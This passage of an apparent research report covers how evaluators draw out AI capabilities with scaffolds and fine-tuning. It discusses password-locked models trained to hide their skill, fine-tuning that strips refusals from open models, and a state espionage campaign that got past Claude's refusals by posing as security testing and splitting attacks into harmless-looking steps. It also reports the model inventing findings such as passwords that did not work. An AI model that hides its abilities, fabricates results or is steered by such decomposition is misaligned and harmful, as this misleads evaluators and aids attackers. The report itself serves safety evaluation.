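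Other tests found that removing a tool barely affects how well strong agents perform when another tool can do the same job. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, ran Claude Code and Codex with their normal tools, with a command line and no editing tools, and with a single tool for running code. For each combination of agent and type of task, success rates differed by no more than three points across these setups. Using only the code tool cost between 25% less and 14% more than the cheapest alternative. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code without the file-editing tools, and separately without the command line. Each change moved its score on the 45 hardest problems by at most one problem, as did using a version of Claude Code from a year earlier.

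Special interfaces used to matter more. Yang and colleagues recount that SWE-agent's developers reported in 2024 a gain of 10.7 points from using a purpose-built interface instead of a plain command line. By 2026, mini-SWE-agent could score above 74% on SWE-bench Verified with about 100 lines of code and only a command line. This fits the idea that developers have trained their models to do much of what once required a scaffold.

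But all of these experiments removed tools that the model could replace. A model can edit a file from the command line, or run a command from a Python program, but it can't replace its only way to run code or reach the internet. Evaluators therefore needn't worry much about which file editor a coding agent has, but they should still worry about a test that leaves out a whole kind of access that a user would have.

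### Whether stronger models depend less on the scaffold

If scaffolds matter less as models improve, evaluators could worry less about them each year. There is some direct evidence that they do. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports that weaker models were more sensitive to the choice of scaffold in Harness-Bench, a test of scaffolds across many models. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model in Liu and Han's study, solved 36 to 38 of the 45 hardest problems in every scaffold. This is good evidence about software repair, because at least seven problems remained unsolved in each scaffold, so a better scaffold had room to raise the score.

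On easier tests, a high score can make the scaffold look unimportant simply because there is little room for improvement. On 391 other problems, Opus 5.5 scored 95.1% in Claude Code and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent. The difference is only 2 points, but it amounts to nearly 30% fewer failures. (It was not significant once Liu and Han allowed for the number of comparisons they had made.)

Before running the experiment, Starace predicted that stronger models would show smaller gaps between their best and worst scaffolds. The three Claude models matched this prediction on the easier GAIA questions, where the gap was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, leaving out the interrupted runs. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, and Starace concluded that better models do not necessarily have smaller elicitation gaps.

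That conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks, because the large gaps for Sonnet and Opus come from comparisons with ReAct, which used different tools. Between the two scaffolds with the same tools, the gaps on the harder questions were 26 points for Haiku, about 4 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus. The gap was smaller for stronger models, as Starace had originally predicted. Gemini is the main exception, with a gap of 11 points despite being one of the strongest models tested.

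Fan and colleagues' results suggest that whether a scaffold helps larger models more or less depends on what it does. Plans and special tools made up for weaknesses that the larger Nemotron models didn't have, so they helped less as the models got bigger. Context management helped the larger models more. With a small context window, it added 12 points to the smallest Nemotron's score and 48 to the largest's. The small model would have failed most of the problems anyway, while the large one could solve them if the scaffold let it keep working. AISI found that newer models also make better use of very long runs, so context management could become more important for them.

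Strong models can still depend on the scaffold when the task is less familiar or the rival scaffold is better suited to the model. GPT-5 scored 33.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% in Codex, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), although these scores come from a public ranking, not a controlled test. Task-specific scaffolds also kept their advantage in the tests in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), which considers whether a capable enough model could remove most of that advantage by constructing useful procedures for itself. The paper notes that the choice of model often explains more of the variation in scores than agent design does, but that this doesn't mean scaffolds will become irrelevant.

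Weaker models may gain more from scaffolds as stronger models become available to write them. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models wrote scaffolds for a weaker model to use on questions about what other people know and believe. The best scaffold raised the weaker model's score from 0.489 to 0.912, close to the 0.939 it reached with a scaffold based on human ideas. Stronger target models gained less because they made fewer errors that a scaffold could correct. An evaluator who tested an open model with the best scaffold a person could write at the time might therefore need to test it again after a much stronger model comes out, even if the old model's weights have not changed.

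## Experiments that retrain the model before testing it

A scaffold uses the model's existing behavior, while fine-tuning changes the weights to make some outputs more likely and others less likely. The new weights apply to every later prompt, including prompts unlike any of the training examples.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to produce the good answers in a set of demonstrations, so it needs someone who can already do the task. Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. It strengthens the model's own successful attempts, so it needs a way to recognise success and a model that sometimes succeeds. If the model succeeds once in 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success in a round of 640 attempts is about 99.8% (1 − 0.99^640), but if it succeeds once in 100,000, the chance is only about 0.6%.

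Anyone who holds a model's weights can fine-tune it, and a developer who has published the weights can't prevent this. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore tells developers to consider both the model they release and the whole range of variants that other people could make from it. Some companies also let customers fine-tune closed models through an interface. The customer uploads examples, and the company does the training and keeps the weights. The company can inspect the examples and refuse the job.

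### Recovering an ability that researchers have hidden

An evaluator who fine-tunes a model and sees its score rise from 20% to 35% can't tell whether the true limit is 36% or 80%. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by hiding an ability they could measure. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Then they tried to recover the good answers without the password. They knew from the score with the password how much there was to recover, so they could see how far each method fell short.

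The experiments used models locked on programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining mistakes in code. For tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a model can learn much less from a single letter than from a worked solution.

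Training a model on demonstrations from one part of a locked subject usually unlocked the rest. When both mathematics and programming were locked, demonstrations of one also unlocked the other, even if each had its own password. But demonstrations from a subject that had never been locked didn't work very well. An evaluator who fine-tunes on harmless tasks might therefore fail to bring out an ability that the model hides only on dangerous ones.

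The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked model on answers from a weaker model, it outperformed the weaker model but often stayed far below its hidden ability, however many answers they used. They note that this weakens an evaluation of Claude 3 in which Anthropic fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

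Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining mistakes, without any good demonstrations. It did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that it rarely produced a correct solution.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) also tested ways to recover abilities that researchers had hidden. Prompting was enough on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered coding ability from the model with the more robust lock. An evaluator who had tried only prompts would have concluded that this model couldn't write the code.

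An artificial lock may be easier to undo than a natural gap in performance. A password-locked model can follow one simple rule, while a real model's failures may depend on context in complicated ways. Greenblatt and colleagues had also trained the model to do the task well, so the good behaviour may have been unusually easy to recover. Even without the password, the model made a real attempt at the task, which reinforcement learning could then improve.

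They checked one of these worries by training very small models with the lock from the beginning, instead of adding it to a finished model. These models could still be unlocked, but doing so took two to four times as much data. The experiments are probably most informative when a method fails. If it can't recover an ability under such favourable conditions, evaluators shouldn't rely on it for a real model, but a method that succeeds here could still miss a natural gap.

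### OpenAI's worst-case test of its own model

Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with skilled staff, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The attacker could retrain gpt-oss extensively but couldn't build such a model from scratch. The researchers simulated this attacker using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system. They trained the model to stop refusing requests, then trained one version for biology with a web browser and another for hacking with a command line and a browser.

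The biology scores rose substantially on many tests. On long questions about the stages of making a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the fine-tuned version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Wallace and colleagues compared it with a version of OpenAI's o3 that didn't refuse. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On a set of outside tests, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

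OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, the level at which it requires stronger safeguards. The comparison contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

Fine-tuning barely improved the model's hacking. Its score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and every model scored zero on five practice networks unless it received hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing produced useful information only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too soon. OpenAI had already trained the model heavily to act as an agent. Other methods, including fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful runs, added no more than four points.

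Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. Someone searching a private copy of a program for flaws might be able to make that many attempts. On a live system, so many attempts would probably attract attention.

"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" acknowledges that its experiments could have missed the true worst case because the training datasets were fairly small, the scaffolds were simple, and the researchers didn't add back the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pre-training. They also didn't fine-tune the rival open models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to those models than it really was.

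The hacking result is a poor guide to newer open models. AISI found that models released from late 2025 onward make much better use of long runs, and several of the weaknesses that limited gpt-oss were failures to manage a long task. OpenAI also had an interest in being able to release the model, and outsiders can't use its internal training system to repeat the test.

### Improving a hacking agent for less than $36

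In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker with far fewer resources, who had eight hours on one data-centre chip and no outside help. Their agent used an open model with 32 billion parameters and succeeded in 58% of single attempts at 36 test challenges from a competition for high-school students.

The researchers tried five ways of improving the model's performance: allowing more attempts, allowing more steps per attempt, having the model rewrite its instructions after each failure, having it redesign its own scaffold, and fine-tuning it on its own successes. Within the budget, the best method raised the score to over 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%.

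That method rewrote the instructions rather than fine-tuning the model. The comparison is also generous, because the 58% is for one attempt, while the improved agent could try each challenge repeatedly. Repeated attempts are realistic when an attacker has a copy of the target, such as a program on their own computer, but not when the target is a login page that locks the account after a few wrong guesses. There, the attacker has to improve the agent beforehand, and fine-tuning becomes more useful.

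Wei and colleagues had the agent attempt 54 practice challenges, then fine-tuned the model on its 33 successful runs. The model then did better on the test challenges, although the only new information in the training was which of its own attempts had worked. Doubling the number of training passes over these runs made the model's attempts more alike, so it benefited less from repeated attempts. An evaluator who fine-tuned for too long could therefore underestimate an attacker who can keep trying. With only 36 test challenges, each one is worth almost 3 percentage points, so small differences between the methods may be due to chance.

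### Restoring knowledge that the developer left out

Some developers remove dangerous material from the pre-training data, hoping that the model never acquires dangerous abilities. Evo 2's developers, who trained an open model on DNA sequences, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. Testing the released model would show the effect of this filter, but not whether fine-tuning would undo it.

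Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned one copy of Evo 2 on 110 genomes of viruses that infect humans and, as a control, another copy on viruses that infect only bacteria. They then tested how well each model predicted which mutations help a virus evade antibodies, using a virus that none of the models had been trained on. They scored each model by the chance that it ranked a randomly chosen evading mutation above a randomly chosen non-evading one, so guessing scores 0.5.

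The original model and the control did no better than guessing. The copy trained on human viruses scored 0.59, and a specialised tool scored 0.8. The gain probably came from the human-virus data, since the control's extra training on other viruses didn't help. But the recovery was slight, and on a simpler test of predicting unseen viral sequences, the difference from the control wasn't statistically significant.

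Boyi Wei, who co-led the hacking study, also co-led a larger test of Evo 2, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025). Less than one chip-hour of fine-tuning on closely related viruses was enough for the model to predict genetic sequences from an unseen species about as well as it predicted harmless DNA. For more distantly related viruses, much longer training reduced the model's prediction error by only about 20% in one family and made no significant difference in another.

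Wei, Che and colleagues also compared the model's predictions of how mutations affect a virus with laboratory measurements, using a rank correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. About 29 chip-hours of fine-tuning raised the correlation from 0.034 to 0.164. This was close to the result for ESM-2, a protein model trained without such a filter, but the fine-tuned model is still a weak predictor. They don't consider it readily usable for harm.

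Neither study could show what Evo 2 would have done without the filter. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) solved this problem by training ESM-2-type protein models in pairs, one on all the data and the other on data without viral proteins. As with the password, the researchers therefore knew what full recovery would look like.

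The filter worked, and worked better on larger models. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored average performance at every size on the two abilities for which Maiwald and colleagues measured the cost. Restoring the more expensive of the two took about $15 of computing for a model with 650 million parameters, at the prices they assumed, and between $47 and $79 for the largest model, which had 3 billion. The cost rose roughly in line with the model's size, and if that continued, a model 100 times larger than the largest would need several thousand dollars. These figures leave out the work of finding and preparing the data, which is easy for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model in each configuration, and their tests measure prediction rather than the ability to cause harm.

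Filtering training data has held up better than other safeguards in language models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a study in which removing text about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning as methods applied after pre-training did. Even the best methods for making a trained model forget something withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. However, Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone with a suitable dataset could undo the filtering in a 6.9-billion-parameter language model for less than $100. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers but does not block them.

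Mildly filtering the training data may barely lower a model's scores in the first place. OpenAI roughly halved the data from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, whose data wasn't cut this way.

An attacker may not need to retrain the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that a language model with no training on biological threats could still answer questions about them if given a textbook or paper containing the answer. A model with a search tool might find such a document itself, but it might also search badly, as people do in fields they don't know. According to the paper, there is no known direct test of this in large models.

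### Whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches it

Training data, like a prompt, can reveal an ability the model already has or give it a new one. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt would make it do the task well. They don't count a prompt that supplies the ability, such as one that includes a French–English dictionary when the task is to translate words.

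A large improvement from very little training suggests that the model already had the ability. *Bits That Count* finds that a single example can often unlock a large share of a model's best performance when the ability is already there. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that changing 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can recover up to half of the gap in performance. At 16 bits each, 100 weights hold 200 bytes, about as much as two or three lines of text, which seems too little to store a complicated new skill.

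Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this idea into a measure. Before the model trains on each example, they record how surprising it finds the correct answer. A probability of 1/2 counts as 1 bit of surprise and a probability of 1/32 as 5 bits. If ℓ_i is the surprise at example i, and L is the finished model's average surprise at new examples, then

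excess description length = the sum of (ℓ_i − L) over all training examples.

Suppose two models start at 5 bits of surprise per example and finish at 1 bit after ten examples. The first drops to 1 bit after one example, so its total surprise above that final level is 4 bits. The second improves slowly, with surprises of 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1, so its total is 20 bits. Their scores before and after training are the same, but the first model probably only needed to learn which of its abilities to use, while the second absorbed much more from the data.

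Teaching a model a new ability usually takes longer because the training has to cover everything the model lacks. If a task requires 100 unrelated facts and each example contains one of them at random, it takes about 519 examples on average to cover every fact. Memorising random answers doesn't raise the measure because it doesn't help with new examples. But the result depends on the training method, and a quick early gain may only mean the model has learned the expected answer format.

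A single training run can also both draw out knowledge a model already has and teach it new facts. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes a model learning the code numbers of medical terms. By the tenth pass through the data, the model had stopped learning codes for terms it already half knew, but it kept learning codes for unfamiliar terms until the twentieth.

The evidence from Evo 2 is similarly mixed. Wei, Che and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the model's internal activity, without changing its weights. The formula predicted the effects of mutations with a correlation of 0.159, about as good as the result after 29 chip-hours of fine-tuning. Much of the useful information therefore seems to have been in the model already, despite the filter. But fitting the formula required several thousand laboratory measurements, and the same kind of formula reached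 about 0.10 when fitted to an ordinary language model with no training on DNA sequences. Some of the success therefore came from the measurements rather than from what Evo 2 had learned about viruses.

In OpenAI's biology test, by contrast, most of the improvement came from ending refusals, which revealed what the model could already do, and from using the browser, which gave the system as a whole a new ability.

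If a model's weights are public, someone who can restore an ability for $80 can use it whether fine-tuning uncovers it or teaches it, so an evaluator mainly needs to know the cost, data and skill required. The distinction between hidden and taught abilities matters more for a closed model. A user who can only write prompts might find a hidden ability by luck, and a model working against its developer could use one deliberately, but neither can use an ability that the model would first have to learn through fine-tuning.

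Whether retraining brings out a hidden ability or teaches a new one also affects which safeguards are worth having. Donoway and colleagues argue that people with few resources may be able to bring out a hidden ability, while teaching one requires more information, in an amount that is easier to predict. Controlling access to data could therefore help against abilities that must be taught. Maiwald and colleagues found some support for this. Their protein models mostly needed data from a particular family of viruses to make good predictions about that family, and training on other families didn't readily substitute for it.

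Finally, if a fine-tuned model's abilities come mostly from the attacker's data, the attacker might do just as well with many other models, and withholding one of them would achieve little. A developer could check this by fine-tuning an existing open model on the same data. OpenAI didn't do this for gpt-oss because it lacked the capacity to retrain every model in the comparison.

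## Cases in which an ability appeared after the test

An evaluation has missed an ability only if a model's published score was low and the same weights later did far better on roughly the same task. Most of the well-known cases that seem to fit this pattern lack part of it. If nobody had tested for the ability, the case shows a gap in testing rather than a test that failed. Improvement after the weights changed may just be ordinary model progress.

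### Project Naptime and the SQLite flaw

In the first half of 2024, Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests. In one group, the model has to exploit a buffer overflow, a fault that lets a program write data past the end of the memory set aside for it. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1 on this group. Meta's researchers concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to greatly change how software is attacked or defended.

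Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, thought the test was unrealistically hard because the model received a program's whole source code and had to reply with a single string, with no room to reason. In June 2024, they published results from Project Naptime, a scaffold that gave existing models a code browser, a debugger and Python. A model could make up to 20 attempts of up to 16 steps each, and the scaffold checked each solution automatically. GPT-4 Turbo's buffer-overflow score rose to 1.00. On a second group of tests, which required the model to crash a program by corrupting its memory, the top score rose from 0.24 to 0.76.

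The second comparison is less reliable than the first. The 0.24 was the best score by any model in Meta's paper, where GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16. Some of the test programs had an unintended fault that made them very easy to crash, and removing it cut GPT-4 Turbo's Naptime score from 0.76 to 0.55. Glazunov and Brand had also added software that detects memory errors more reliably, which helped models even with Meta's original prompt. The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's results with the easy crash removed and the better detection in place for the memory-corruption tests.

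| Setup | Buffer overflow | Memory corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt, one attempt | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, one attempt | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.55 |

On buffer overflows, most of the gain came from the tools and the extra steps, since one attempt with Naptime scored far higher than 20 without it. On memory corruption, one attempt with Naptime was only slightly better than one with the plain prompt, and most of the gain came from repeating the attempt. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored slightly lower with Naptime than with the plain prompt on its first attempt (0.22 against 0.27), but reached 0.58 with Naptime after 20 attempts.

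The Naptime scaffold barely helped the weakest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. With 20 attempts at the buffer-overflow tests, it scored 0.19 without Naptime and 0.21 with it. Smaller models struggled partly because the prompt left out that they had to exploit a flaw. Adding one sentence about this raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

In this case, the test understated what the model could do. Glazunov and Brand reran Meta's prompt before trying their own setup, Naptime, and got 0.02 for GPT-4 Turbo, so a change in the model can't explain the rise. The higher score came within six months. It didn't depend on a later invention, because Google had been working on Naptime since mid-2023, before Meta published its results.

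But getting a perfect score on these tests is much easier than real hacking, because every test program contains a flaw that the model can always reach by typing input. Glazunov and Brand thought that models still had to improve substantially before they would make much difference to a security researcher's daily work.

About four months later, Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, found a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. The team gave the agent recent changes to SQLite's code, with trivial ones removed by hand, and asked it to look for related faults that the changes had left unfixed (Google Project Zero, 2024). In the successful run, the agent's first test case failed because it relied on a missing extension. The agent then picked a different built-in feature, wrote a new query and crashed the program. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day they received the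 report, before any official release included it.

The team then tried to find the flaw by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of partly random inputs. After 150 processor-hours, the fuzzer hadn't found it. Even so, the team thought a fuzzer built specifically for the target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep.

The Big Sleep run that found the SQLite flaw used Gemini 1.5 Pro, whereas Naptime's best-known scores came from GPT-4 Turbo. Gemini 1.5 Pro had also done well in Naptime, scoring 0.99 on buffer overflows, so Big Sleep may not have depended on a better model. But this was the team's first extensive experiment on real software, so the result revealed a missing test rather than contradicting an earlier low score.

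### ARC-AGI and the scaffolds built by outsiders

Each puzzle in the ARC-AGI tests shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after an unexplained change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People can usually do this without training, but GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024.

In December 2024, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, published results for a preview version of o3 in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. The model scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle, at a cost of about $26 per puzzle. With 1,024 samples it scored 87.5%, at about $4,560 per puzzle.

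Most of the rise from 5% doesn't count as a missed ability, because o3 was a new model and OpenAI had trained it on three-quarters of the public training puzzles. Only the last 12 points came from giving the same weights more compute, about 172 times as much. That is roughly 5 points per tenfold increase, close to what McFadyen and colleagues later measured on Humanity's Last Exam. ARC Prize also tested both compute settings at the same time, so o3 had no earlier low score. OpenAI released a different version of o3 the following April, so neither score applies to the public model.

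François Chollet, who created the puzzles, wrote that no amount of extra compute would have given GPT-4 these results. That may be true of compute alone, but scaffolds had already raised other models' scores substantially. According to Kowatek's *OpenAI's o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*, the best score before o3 was 53%. The researcher Jeremy Berman reached it by combining Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an evolutionary search and a tool for running code. The reasoning model o1 had scored at most 32%.

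The clearest ARC-AGI case came a year later, on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 per puzzle. Another company, Poetiq, put the model in a refinement loop, a scaffold in which a model repeatedly improves a candidate solution using feedback on its errors. This method suits ARC-AGI puzzles because a correct rule must reproduce all the example pairs, and a program can check that before submitting an answer. ARC Prize (2025) verified that the model scored 54% with this scaffold, at about $31 per puzzle.

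TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) dates Poetiq's first announcement to 20 November 2025. Google had released Gemini 3 Pro earlier that month, so the gain took less than three weeks. The test set has 120 puzzles, so the loop solved roughly 28 more of them, far too many to attribute to chance.

Poetiq's system cost 38 times as much per puzzle as the plain model, but the extra spending explains only part of the gain. Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's own version with much longer reasoning, scored 45% at about $77 per puzzle. Poetiq's system scored 9 points higher for less than half the cost, so an evaluator who tested Google's most expensive setup would still have underestimated what the model could do.

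Poetiq reported a similar gain with Claude Opus 4.5. In December it reported 75% on the public puzzles with GPT-5.2, without adjusting the scaffold for that model (The Decoder, *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*). Moving the scaffold to a new model took little work, but it was built for one kind of puzzle. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) write in *ARC Prize 2025* that more general versions are possible only where something can check the answers. They also suspect that Gemini 3 had seen a lot of ARC data in training, because its reasoning used the correct colour codes although the prompt never mentioned them. That may have raised both of its scores, but it doesn't explain the gap between them.

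ARC-AGI-3, which followed in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. To score a model on a level, the number of moves a human needs is divided by the number the model needs, and the result is squared. A model that needs five times as many moves as a person therefore earns 4%. The best frontier model scored 0.5% at release. The ARC Prize Foundation explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that it withheld scaffolds and tools on purpose. It wanted to measure how well models cope with something new, and scores obtained with a tailored scaffold would partly have reflected the skill of the people who wrote it.

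The foundation also tested scaffolds that researchers had developed using three of the games. One of these scaffolds raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on another game from 0.0% to 97.1%. On a different game, the model scored 0.0% both with and without the scaffold. The company Symbolica (2026) reported that its own scaffold raised the same model's score across all the public games from 0.2% to 36%. Nobody had verified that score, and public games are a poor test because developers can study them in advance. To demonstrate this, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

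A later result is much harder to explain away because it comes from games that the foundation doesn't publish. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% at its highest reasoning setting in the standard setup, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. A second setup kept the model's internal reasoning from one move to the next and compacted long conversations. With that setup, the model scored 98.6% at the same reasoning setting and 99.9% at a lower one.

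The second setup used OpenAI's own features for managing context and nothing designed for the games. It also cost less, about $17,000 against $26,000 for the highest setting, so the gain didn't come from spending more. The standard setup had made the model rediscover things it already knew. An evaluator who used only the standard setup would have concluded that GPT-6 Astra learned new games less efficiently than people do, but in the second setup it needed fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

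Gains like these can later become part of the model itself. The ARC-AGI-3 paper predicts that AI companies will build the best general scaffolds into their own products. Step-by-step reasoning began as a way of prompting GPT-3, and OpenAI later developed the idea into o1.

### The espionage campaign built around Claude Code

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The attackers built a framework around Claude Code that split each attack into small tasks, assigned them to several copies of the model and tracked progress over several days. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic estimates that the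 model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

The attackers built the framework mostly from ordinary open-source security tools and wrote their own code mainly to connect them. Goemans and colleagues cite the campaign as an example of a complex scaffold that becomes more useful as base models improve.

The campaign is weaker evidence that a test failed. Anthropic's account mentions no earlier test in which Claude was unable to run a campaign like this, and doesn't name the version of the model. The closest thing to an earlier measurement is another case of misuse that Anthropic identified in June 2025, in which people directed the hacking much more closely. But different people carried out that attack, so comparing the two can't separate the effect of the scaffold from the operators' skill or from any change in the model. On the published evidence, the campaign is another case of a missing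 test. A practice network like AISI's The Last Ones would come closer to measuring the ability than a set of short hacking puzzles.

The attackers also had to get past Claude's training to refuse harmful requests. They claimed to be doing legitimate security testing, and each small task looked harmless by itself. In Goemans and colleagues' terms, this was at least partly a mitigation failure, since Anthropic may have known that Claude could do each task. Testing a version of the model that never refuses would have removed one obstacle to discovering the ability in advance, but the evaluator would still have needed a similar framework to learn what the tasks could achieve together.

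The model often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic is the only source for most of these facts. Outsiders can't check the estimate of 80% to 90%, which depends on what counts as tactical work.

### The factoring records of September 2026

Anyone can verify the recent factoring records by multiplying the factors, but AI's contribution to them is harder to judge. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a very large number. Researchers measure progress in factoring with a published list of challenge numbers.

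The previous factoring record, a 250-digit number, was set in February 2020. Eric Lu, of the AI company Cognition, factored a 260-digit number on 3 September 2026, according to *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (Gudipati, 2026). Sixteen days later, Weis published the factors of a slightly larger number in *RSA-896* (2026) and wrote that he had found them with Claude.

Claude's main contribution was adapting existing factoring software to run on graphics chips (GPUs). Claude also managed the computation, which used up to 2,048 of Anthropic's GPUs in the gaps between other jobs, according to technews (2026), *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話*, a Japanese summary of Weis's post. The computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to Eisele (2026), *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* That works out to an average of about 1,100 GPUs running at once.

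The underlying algorithm did not get faster. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks such records, attributes the year's factorings to faster engineering and estimates that a standard 2,048-bit key is still about 35 billion times harder to break. But Weis considers older 1,024-bit keys vulnerable to many organisations that own a data centre's worth of GPUs.

Nobody seems to have tested earlier whether Claude could break a factoring record, so this too is a case of a missing test. Such a test would have been unusual, since evaluators don't normally give a model 30 GPU-years. The ability belonged to the whole system, which included the factoring software, Anthropic's idle chips and a person who thought the project worth trying. An evaluator could have tested one part of it with much less compute, by asking whether the model could adapt a large scientific program to run on GPUs. A good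 result would have suggested that many slow computations would soon become faster, though it probably wouldn't have shown which one somebody would try first.

At first, it was unclear whether Lu had used AI to set his record. Scientific American reported that he apparently had not, but noted that Devin, Cognition's coding agent, had produced conflicting accounts. A Slovak-language news item by kjfriedo, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, credits both GPUs and AI agents. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) treats the two records as a pair, but AI assistance is much better documented for Weis's record than for Lu's.

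### A Linux flaw found without a scaffold

In May 2025, Sean Heelan used o3 without a scaffold to find a previously unknown flaw in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. An attacker could have exploited the flaw remotely. Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* stresses that he used only the model's ordinary programming interface, with no agents or tools. OpenAI had released o3 in mid-April, less than seven weeks before the discovery.

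Seven months earlier, Big Sleep had used a debugger and a code browser to find its flaw in SQLite. The comparison is loose because the two flaws may not have been equally hard to find, but Heelan's success suggests that a better model could now do alone some of what had recently required special software. As far as Irregular's account shows, o3 had not scored low on this task in any earlier test, and ordinary progress in the base model is the most likely explanation for the result.

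The plain setup still produced about 50 false findings for every real one, by Irregular's estimate, and somebody had to sort through them. If each of the model's reports had a 1-in-50 chance of being right, an evaluator who checked ten of them would have found nothing 82% of the time (0.98^10). Evaluators can therefore miss an ability even with the right setup if they stop too early. A scaffold that ran each suspected attack and discarded those that did nothing would probably have saved much of the checking.

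In most of this field, models and scaffolds have improved together, and nobody can say how much each contributed. Finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, detected 37% of the planted flaws one year and 86% the next, using both better models and better systems. After Irregular began testing models on more realistic software, it found three previously unknown flaws in real programs with the system it uses for evaluations. The change in that case was to the task, since a model can't discover a new flaw in a test made only of known ones.

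### Why cases can't show how often tests fail

| Case | Earlier score on a similar task | Same weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Naptime, buffer overflows | 0.05, then 1.00 | Yes |
| Big Sleep, SQLite flaw | None | Unclear |
| o3 at high compute | None; both settings tested together | Yes |
| Poetiq, ARC-AGI-2 | 31%, then 54% | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7%, then 98.6% | Yes |
| Espionage campaign | None published | Unknown |
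| RSA-896 | None known | Unknown |
| Heelan, Linux flaw | None known | No, a new model |

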